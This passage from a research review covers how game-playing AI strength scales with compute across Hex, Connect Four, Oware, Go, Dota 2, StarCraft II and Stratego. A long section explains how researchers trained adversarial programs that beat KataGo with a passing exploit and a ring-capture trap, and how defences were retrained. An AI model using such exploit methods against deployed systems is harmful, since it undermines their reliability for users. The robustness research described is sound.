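The model has since become a reference line for language models. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove that keeping the best of n independent attempts instead of the best of m gains exactly 400 × log10(n/m) Elo points, whatever the distribution of scores, provided there are no exact ties. They compared this line with four language-model agents working on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning, each with a test-time compute budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, so building on their earlier work helped them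 more than fresh attempts would have. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in the pooled results.

### Perfect play on larger boards

Setting the rating in Jones's formula to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play. For the 9-by-9 board,

510 × log10(FLOP) = 4,400 + 430 × 9 = 8,270,

so log10(FLOP) is about 16.2 and the requirement is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. Adding one to the board's side raises the logarithm by 430/510, or 0.84, which multiplies the compute by seven.

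| Board | Compute for perfect play, from the fitted line | Largest training budget Jones used |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP | 10^12 FLOP |
| 5-by-5 | 7 × 10^12 FLOP | 3 × 10^13 FLOP |
| 7-by-7 | 3 × 10^14 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP |
| 9-by-9 | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP |
| 19-by-19 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP (extrapolated) | none |

Jones tested such predictions within his range by fitting the formula to only the smaller boards and using it to predict the frontier on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as he added more board sizes to the fit.

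The figure for a 19-by-19 board, the size used in Go, is about 40 million times Jones's largest training budget. It lies far outside the data and assumes that the factor of seven holds for ten more steps in board size. If the board-size coefficient were 5 per cent too low or too high and the line still passed through the 9-by-9 result, the estimate would change by a factor of 2.6. A bend in the line could change it much more. MoHex also can't play perfectly on boards that large, so nobody could check whether an agent had reached zero.

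The estimate illustrates how a goal can require too much compute to reach even when returns are steady. On every board, ten times the compute adds 500 points, but the compute needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the board's side length.

### Trading training compute for search

All of these ratings come from agents that searched 64 positions before each move, both in training and in the rating matches. Jones also took snapshots of networks trained on the 9-by-9 board and varied only the number of positions searched during play, from 1 to 512. Searching more positions made the same network much stronger, but the gains again followed an S-curve and eventually levelled off.

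He then compared the combinations of training and search that reach a given rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold reduction in test-time compute at the same rating. For example, if an agent needs 225 units of compute per move to reach some rating, one with ten times the training compute would need only 15, and one with a hundred times would need 1. The trade ends when the search has shrunk to a single position, because it can't shrink any further.

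Whether extra training or extra search uses less total compute depends on how much the agent will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Increasing training compute tenfold adds nine times the original amount and saves 14/15 of the search compute. This reduces total compute only if the agent would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on search over its lifetime.

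Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might face.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, gave every Connect Four agent the same amount of compute per move, so agents with larger networks searched fewer positions. Strength rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below that trend. The network that makes the best use of training compute may therefore be too slow to play well under a time limit.

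### Connect Four and Pentago

In their main experiments, Neumann and Gros used Connect Four and Pentago to test whether Jones's pattern holds beyond Hex. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6-by-6 board, rotate one quarter of the board after each placement, and try to line up five. A Connect Four player has at most 7 options per turn, while a Pentago player can have up to 288.

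Neumann and Gros trained each network six times from different random starting points and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. A solver provided perfect play in Connect Four. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent from their best agent by giving it ten times the usual search and restricting its early moves to those a 4-terabyte database listed as optimal.

They analysed the results using playing strength, the quantity whose logarithm is the Elo rating:

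Elo = 400 × log10(strength).

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a player's strength to a number of lottery tickets. A player with 300 tickets has a three in four chance of winning against an opponent with 100. In the random-number model, the tickets are the numbers each player draws. If Elo rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as compute to the power c/400.

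When every network was trained until it stopped improving, playing strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a network ten times as large was about 350 Elo points stronger. For the best network at each compute budget, strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55 in both games. In Connect Four, the trend with network size held until networks came within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

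The table compares these frontiers with Hex and with Oware, a third game that Neumann and Gros had trouble with. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

| Game | Exponent for compute | Elo gain per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
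| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

The straight line appears in all four games, but its slope varies more than threefold, so a slope measured in one game is a poor guide to the slope in another. The slopes in Connect Four and Pentago are close to those that Zheng and colleagues measured in two single-player video games. Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex was so much steeper, but they suggested that the cause might be the game itself or Jones's choice to vary the depth of his networks as well as their width. They also left most training settings at their default values, and better settings might change the slopes.

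The lower slopes are also evidence against the random-number model as a general account of games. In the model, the player with the better number always wins. Draws and chance in a real game can bring results closer to even, so the lower slopes don't show that training worked worse than random guessing.

### How large the network should be

The two exponents together give the best network size for a training budget. The best strength achievable with training compute C grows as C^0.55. If the best network for each budget stays a fixed number of Elo points below its fully trained level, strength also grows as N^0.88, where N is the network's parameter count. Both can hold only if N grows as C to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. With ten times the compute, a developer should then make the network about 4.2 times as large and use the rest of the increase for more experience. The sizes of the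 best agents in Neumann and Gros's data closely matched this prediction.

For any given compute budget, the best agent could still have improved a good deal with more training. However, training it further would have taken more compute than reaching the same strength with a larger network and stopping earlier. A developer who trains an agent until its playing strength levels off is therefore using compute inefficiently.

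Neumann and Gros applied this rule to DeepMind's programs. If it holds for Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. The slow progress late in DeepMind's training curves would fit this explanation, since a network that is too small spends much of its training near its plateau. But the idea remains untested for Go, DeepMind used a different type of network on a far more complicated game, and the Oware exponents imply a much smaller mismatch in network size.

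### Why strength might follow a power law

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the cause in the positions that agents meet during training. Every game begins from the same position, and each move multiplies the number of positions that can follow. In a simplified game with two choices per turn and random play, the opening position occurs in every game, each of the two positions after one move occurs in half of them, and each of the four after two moves occurs in a quarter. A position's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, where the most common position has rank 1. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law.

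In AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of board positions follows Zipf's law: it is roughly inversely proportional to rank raised to a power between about 0.8 and 1.0. This allowed Neumann and Gros to test a theory that Michaud and colleagues proposed for language models. In that theory, a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and each takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A network ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills, but the additional ones are useful less and less often, so the remaining error falls as a power law in network size.

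The Connect Four agents partly fitted the theory. Neumann and Gros used a solver to find the true value of each position. Larger networks judged positions more accurately, and all networks did better on common positions than on rare ones. The second result was surprising because the rare positions are easier. They usually come late in the game, when few moves remain, and the solver evaluates them much faster. The agents' accuracy depended more on how often they had seen a position than on how hard it was.

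The theory also predicts that error rises abruptly beyond the last piece a network has room for. But the measured error rose gradually, probably because positions resemble one another and a network does not learn each one separately.

To test whether the frequency of positions affects the exponent linking strength to network size, Neumann and Gros varied the randomness in trained agents' move choices. They kept to a range where the agents' chance of choosing a best move did not change. Changing the randomness changed both the position frequencies and the exponent, which they consider evidence of a causal effect. At the lowest randomness settings, a few games repeated so often that they supplied 75 to 90 per cent of the positions, which makes those results hard to interpret. Neumann and Gros also have no complete theory of how errors on individual positions add up to an Elo rating.

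### Where larger networks play worse

In Oware and Checkers, strength rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents with other training settings reached higher ratings, so the larger agents had not reached perfect play.

Neumann and Gros connect the decline to how these games end. Players capture pieces until few remain, so many games pass through the same small set of nearly empty boards. In Oware, the 160 or so most common positions all come from the opening. Among the positions ranked after those, the share from the endgame jumps to more than 80 per cent. Connect Four and Pentago boards fill up as play continues, so their late positions are varied and individually rare.

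The larger Oware networks evaluated endgames more accurately than the smaller ones did, but openings less accurately. In the largest network, the error on openings fell early in training and later rose, while the error on endgames kept falling. This trade-off is bad for a player that uses search, because the network's evaluations matter far more in the opening than near the end of a game.

Neumann and Gros propose that the network evaluates openings less well because their correct values keep changing. As both sides improve, the same opening position leads to different results, and the network has to relearn it, whereas a nearly finished game has the same winner throughout training. Earlier research had found that changing targets can leave some of a network's neurons inactive, so a large network that has learned many endgames may no longer have the capacity to relearn the openings.

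This explanation is uncertain. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and in their 2022 paper Neumann and Gros had suspected a different cause, the format in which the program passed the Oware board to the network. They had seen a similar failure in a toy problem. That failure disappeared when a new network took over self-play only after beating the old one, as in AlphaGo Zero.

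Oware's compute frontier rose in a straight line despite these failures because its best results came from small and medium-sized networks. But a frontier can't rise far beyond the performance of the largest network that trains properly. The steady gains in Hex depended on the training method working at every network size Jones tried, which more compute alone does not guarantee.

### Limits of the Elo scale

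A higher rating does not always bring a practical benefit. Fogelson and colleagues point out that chess engines can still improve, even though a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. They suggest that strength might have no upper bound in some games where nobody knows the best strategy. In Hex, where Jones could measure perfect play, the frontier stopped rising at a definite rating.

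Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which this fails so completely that ratings carry no information. Agents trained by the same method may also share habits, and matches among them would not reveal a weakness that none of them exploits.

Neumann and Gros checked for this in Connect Four by recalculating the ratings using only games against versions of the solver weakened by different amounts. The exponent for network size barely changed. This check isn't possible in full-board Go, so a program's rating reflects only the opponents its developers chose to include.

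## Did more training remove the weaknesses of Go programs?

KataGo's Elo ratings come from games against other versions of KataGo, so they are a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent that plays very differently. Game theorists measure a player's worst case by its exploitability, which is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against it beyond the result of perfect play. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a player with no exploitability, which suggests that long self-play might remove a program's weaknesses. Nobody can calculate exploitability for full-board Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but researchers can find a lower limit for a program by training an opponent solely to beat it.

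### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. The attacker's network had 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it faced, and started from random play. It learned by nearly the same method as KataGo, but played all its training games against frozen copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker therefore needed to run a copy of KataGo, but didn't need access to the network's weights.

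The attacker would have learned very little from losing every game, so it first played an early, weak KataGo network without search. It moved on to a stronger network whenever it won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the latest network, Wang and colleagues increased that network's search in steps, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. Without search, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and passed. But under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, the area did not count while the stray stones remained. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games after about 20 GPU-days of training. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely,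 so they trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place.

The second attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo form a ring around it, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save its stones by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

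Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to this attacker. With 4,096 simulations per move, it lost 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best humans at around 128 simulations per move. At 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion simulations for each of five decisive positions from other games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

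Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the estimated total for KataGo. A version with roughly half that training won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations. But the attacker plays ordinary Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and a public Go server ranked it at about novice level after more than 2,300 games. So a novice can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals, who beat novices, and Elo ratings can't represent a circle like this.

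Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trap by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the same server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have used the trap against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt, so the weakness isn't specific to KataGo's training run.

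### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Wu has evidence that the ring itself causes KataGo's mistake. In a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he writes that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring. In many of the positions it misjudges, the error disappears if he edits the board to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded.

Wu suspected that the weakness came from KataGo's use of a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, for example by passing a count of nearby empty points from stone to stone. The rule would work on most groups, but if a group formed a ring, the count could travel all the way round and include the same points twice.

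Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, so it could relate distant parts of the board directly. With deep search, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attacker retrained to beat it. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause.

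In self-play, both sides use the same network. If the network rates a surrounded ring as safe, the opponent doesn't try to capture it, so its owner rarely loses it despite ignoring the danger. The game results therefore contain almost nothing that would correct the error. Random exploration is unlikely to help much, because the trap takes many coordinated moves. In one of his games, Pelrine had placed the inner group by move 36 and finished surrounding the ring by move 122.

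Rare positions also have very little effect on a rating. Suppose a program makes a mistake that decides one ordinary game in 10,000, and it would have lost half of those games anyway. Correcting the mistake would raise its expected score against an equal opponent by 0.00005, or about 0.03 Elo points. But an opponent who can reliably bring about the position wins nearly every game. The Connect Four networks' poorer judgement of rare positions was a milder form of the same problem.

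More self-play did not remove the weakness in Tseng and colleagues' own training runs. They tested successive versions of their transformer and of a small convolutional network against two fixed ring attackers. As training continued, both networks became stronger and more vulnerable to these attackers. Some of the increase in vulnerability may come from the choice of attackers, which had trained against strong, finished networks and may have been poorly suited to weaker ones. The runs were also small, at no more than 563 GPU-days each.

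### Training against the attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting some self-play games from hand-made positions that contained rings. These games made up 0.08 per cent of self-play from December 2022, and later a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

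The same thing happened over the following year. Tseng and colleagues found two attacks that beat KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. One involved another ring of stones. In the other, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so the attacker saves a group that was practically lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

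In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack won 3 per cent of games, down from 65 per cent, and the two-stone attack won 0 per cent, down from 91 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring attacker for 293 GPU-days, and it won 75 per cent of games against the same network.

The researchers also tried a more systematic defence over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18 per cent of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With 256 simulations, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each attacker it trained on. It still lost to the attacker from the final round, and to a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo.

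The table shows how the attacks performed against each defended program. The compute shares include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The first row uses Tseng and colleagues' higher estimate of KataGo's compute, which reduces the original attacker's share from 14 to 10 per cent.

| Program attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate (program's simulations per move) | Attacker's compute as share of program's |
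|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final round's ring | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
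| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 simulations, no later attack matched the original attack's 97 per cent win rate, and the new attack on the nine-round version almost stopped working. The transformer's result is less striking because the attacker had several times as much training compute as the transformer, most of it carried over from the original attack on KataGo.

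The nine rounds of training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 simulations, the original network beat the retrained one in 66 per cent of games, a difference of about 107 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for better defence. KataGo's developers used far fewer special positions, partly to preserve normal play.

These results cover networks up to May 2024. The KataGo project has since introduced larger networks and continued training, so the win rates may not apply to the current program.

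### Average strength and worst-case failures

These results arguably matter little for ordinary Go, or for people who use KataGo to analyse it, because the mistakes almost never arise there. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 simulations, more than 600 points above the best human at the time. All the defended KataGo networks in the table also remain well above human level. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

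More targeted training might also remove the weaknesses eventually. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes far less compute than training the attack. Their nine defence phases took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attack phases took 5,114. A faster way to find new attacks would let developers train against many more of them. The team also suggested training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself, but did not test this in Go.

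Results on small boards give some support to this optimism. The characteristic attacks worked only on boards of 11-by-11 or larger. Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, in the sense that KataGo finds most of the best opening lines. A program can apparently avoid these weaknesses when the game is small enough for training to cover it well. The full board has far too many positions to cover this way, so a program has to apply what it learned in one position to others like it.

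KataGo generalized poorly from one attack using rings of stones to the next. It learned to stop each attacker it trained against, but the next variation beat it again. To a human, the attacks in the nine rounds are minor variations, and anyone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the rest.

KataGo's training compute nearly doubled between the June 2022 and May 2024 networks, from about 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days. It became stronger in ordinary play, yet a ring attack still won most games against the later network, even at 65,536 simulations per move. This supports the second premise of the argument from Go, that training had not reached perfect play. It also shows that average performance can keep improving while a serious mistake remains, so a rising rating is not evidence that such mistakes are gone. The largest reductions in KataGo's known weaknesses came after people found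 the failures and added them to its training, which is different from running the same self-play for longer.

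## Did other games show the same returns to compute?

In Go, Hex and Connect Four, both players see the whole board and a game lasts at most a few hundred moves. Many video games last far longer, and some games hide information from the players. Researchers can use these games to test whether the gains in Go came from the general procedure of acting, scoring and updating or depended on the type of game. Developers have trained systems that play several of them at top human level, but the large projects changed their methods and their compute together, so separating the effects of the two requires controlled experiments on smaller games.

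### OpenAI Five in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with roughly 150 moves in Go. It learned mainly by self-play and used no search, so every decision came directly from its neural network.

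*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the ten-month run that trained OpenAI Five. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to none, in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of its 117 characters. By then, updating the network had taken about 770 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That figure excludes generating the games, which took about twice as much computation as the updates.

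Berner and colleagues at OpenAI tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Random play scores 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 per cent of games. The rating rose quickly to 200 early in training and more slowly after that. This curve is a poor measure of the returns to compute, because they enlarged the network and changed the game's version, inputs and available actions during training. They also rated every earlier network on the final version of the game, which put those networks at a disadvantage.

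OpenAI changed the network or the game more than twenty times while training OpenAI Five, without restarting. It then trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used about a fifth of the compute and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, a lead of roughly 680 Elo points. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower strength, so its plateau came from its training history, and stronger play was still possible in Dota 2. Rerun needed less compute partly because OpenAI already knew the right settings, many of which it had learned during the first run.

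Berner and colleagues also measured how much faster training becomes with more hardware. With eight times as much experience in each update, a small test run reached a rating of 175 in about 40 per cent as many updates and 40 per cent of the time, but used about 3.2 times as much compute. The tests covered only early training, and OpenAI had not tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Berner and colleagues suspect that larger batches help more later in training.

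The quality of the experience mattered even more in these tests. Training on each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and training on it eight times may have kept the program from becoming competent. Experience only a few minutes old also slowed training noticeably, because an earlier version of the policy had produced it.

### AlphaStar in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games. Imitation alone gave it an average rating of 3,699 on the official online ladder, above 84 per cent of human players.

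DeepMind then trained 12 agents with RL, each on 32 TPU chips for 44 days, or about 46 TPU-years in total. After 27 days, AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.5 per cent of players, and after 44 days in the top 0.15 per cent. Its final ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three factions it played. RL therefore added more than 2,000 rating points, but smaller experiments suggest that compute could not have produced this gain without the human games.

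Those experiments used one map and one pairing of factions, and limited RL to 10 billion game steps. Each row from "Imitation, then RL" onwards adds one feature to the row above it.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
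| Strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |
| Opponents trained to beat the main agent | 1,693 |
| Opponents trained to beat the whole group | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the "very easy" opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. Random exploration is extremely unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. From human games, the agent learned strategies that it would not have found by itself. Even when the agent started by imitating humans, RL added only 84 points until DeepMind also kept the agent close to human play.

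In Go, by contrast, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero took less than a day to overtake a network trained on human games. But the StarCraft experiment tested only one amount of compute, so it doesn't show that a self-taught agent would fail however much it had.

The last two rows of the table come from what DeepMind called a league, in which some agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others, much like the attackers that researchers later trained against KataGo. Those agents also use compute, so the extra compute may account for some of the 284 points they added.

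The agent trained by plain self-play forgot how to beat some opponents it used to defeat, but its rating barely showed this. It reached 1,519 Elo, compared with 1,540 for an agent trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. Vinyals and colleagues also measured each agent's win rate against the earlier version of itself that it did worst against. This averaged 46 per cent for the self-play agent and 71 per cent for the other agent.

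### Stratego became cheaper and stronger at once

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A player also has to be unpredictable, because an opponent can exploit any habit.

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, presented DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned Stratego by self-play without search. They claimed it played at human-expert level, based on games on an online platform. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, dispute the weight of that evidence because most strong players had already left the platform. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked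 players it faced.

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. The two programs compare as follows.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
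| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion |

One of DeepNash's developers recalled its training time from memory, so its cost is approximate. The two programs never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works. Still, Ataraxos was clearly much better against top humans, and it learned from about a thirtieth as many games. Faster chips and a faster simulator only make each game cheaper, so they can't explain why Ataraxos needed fewer games, and much of the improvement must have come from better methods.

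One of the changes addressed a problem specific to games with hidden information. If one side bluffs more, the other should challenge more, which makes bluffing less effective, so self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. Ataraxos makes large updates early in training, while a strong penalty keeps its play varied, and then shrinks the updates and the penalty together. This damps the cycles without limiting later progress.

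Ataraxos also trains only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. The program also learned more from each game and ended up stronger, though Sokota and colleagues could not fully explain why. Search during play added another 123 Elo points, equivalent to an expected score of 67 per cent against the same network without search.

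A similar method worked at an even smaller scale in Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs, with a win or loss as the only reward. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Here too, training on only the most informative moves halved the compute needed for each round.

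### Why average reward rises in jumps

None of these projects trained networks of many sizes with many different amounts of compute, as Jones did in Hex, so they don't show how much playing strength improves with each tenfold increase in compute. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) ran experiments of that kind on video games in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Most of their games had one player, and success in such games is usually measured by average score.

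Average scores can rise unevenly even when learning is steady. In the shooting game Starpilot, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20. The score therefore jumps at a point that depends on the game's scoring rules.

Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any network in the family needs to reach that score. Suppose one network averages 15 points after 8 × 10^15 FLOP, a smaller one reaches that score after 3 × 10^15, and no other size needs less. Both networks then have an intrinsic performance of 3 × 10^15 FLOP.

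With this measure, the compute frontier is a straight line by definition. It therefore can't reveal whether returns are diminishing, or predict what score a larger budget would bring. It is useful for comparing network size with experience. Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I approximately follows

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are constants fitted for each game. The first term is the shortfall caused by a small network, and the second is the shortfall caused by limited experience. Longer training shrinks only the second term, so each network levels off at a height set by its size, as in Hex.

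Two games also had a more direct measure. In CoinRun, an agent either reaches a coin or fails. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio of failures to successes by about 60 per cent in the easy version and 67 per cent in the hard one. In the easy version, an agent that failed once for every 10 successes would fail once for every 25 after a tenfold increase.

The other was a one-against-one version of Dota 2, where TrueSkill followed a similar rule except at the highest ratings. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this family of networks has a maximum rating, but they had too little data at that level to estimate it.

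### How the best network size grows

If compute is proportional to network size times experience, the formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget between the two. The best network size grows as compute to the power 1 / (1 + α_N/α_E). The table compares the measured exponents with those from Connect Four and Pentago and from pre-training, and shows what each implies for a tenfold increase in compute.

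| Task | Exponent | Growth in network | Growth in experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Starpilot and FruitBot (Hilton and colleagues) | 0.40–0.65 | 2.5–4.5× | 4.0–2.2× |
| Dota 2, one against one (Hilton and colleagues) | 0.76 | 5.8× | 1.7× |
| Starpilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.44 | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.43 | 2.7× | 3.7× |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.62 | 4.2× | 2.4× |
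| Language-model pre-training | about 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |

Zheng and colleagues measured network size in operations per observation, so their figures are only roughly comparable with the others. Hilton and colleagues consider their exponents uncertain because they took snapshots from single long runs instead of tuning a separate run for each budget. They could not rule out that careful measurement would give an exponent of about 0.5 everywhere.

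The amount of training needed by a network of a given size varied much more. To use compute efficiently, a Dota 2 network needed about 2,000 times as much training as a network of the same size that learned to label handwritten digits.

### What a longer horizon costs

Hilton and colleagues suspected that much of this difference came from the horizon, the number of steps between an action and the resulting reward. They tested the idea by turning digit recognition into an RL task. At each step, the agent labels a random digit and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Only the latest action affects the reward, but they made the algorithm also give credit to earlier actions, over a span h that they varied from 1 to 256 steps.

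The misplaced credit adds noise to every update. In theory, the variance of the updates has a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon h, and averaging out twice the variance takes twice the experience. The results mostly matched the theory, with the number of steps an agent needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy growing roughly as a + b × h, where a and b depend on the network. Once h is large, doubling it therefore doubles the compute needed for the same result. The exponent for the best network size changed much less, so a longer horizon mainly increased the compute needed.

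This experiment leaves out exploration, and its steps don't affect one another. In Dota 2, earlier actions affect later situations, so looking further ahead can help. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent and found that it won more often when they extended the span over which it counted future rewards from 3 minutes to between 6 and 12, although the benefit shrank at the longest spans.

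### Predicting larger runs in Starpilot and Craftax

Hilton and colleagues could not predict scores at larger compute budgets, but Zheng and colleagues predicted strength at larger budgets by using Elo ratings instead of scores. In Craftax, an agent gathers resources, fights enemies and descends through underground levels.

The researchers also used small runs to choose the settings for larger ones. The best batch size grew with compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. At 10^17 FLOP, ten times the largest budget used for these fits, the predicted settings scored within about 2 per cent of the best ones they tried. At 10^18 FLOP, the predicted network was 31 per cent too large in Starpilot and 3 per cent too large in Craftax, which lowered performance by only 8 and 25 Elo points respectively.

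The largest Craftax run fell short of its predicted rating, but its score of 54.0 per cent was far above the previous published best of 20.6 per cent. It used 135 billion frames of experience, while the earlier agent had used 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues trained it with A2C, a simple algorithm from 2016, so a better learning algorithm probably doesn't explain the gain. But the two agents had different networks and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of 34 times as much experience.

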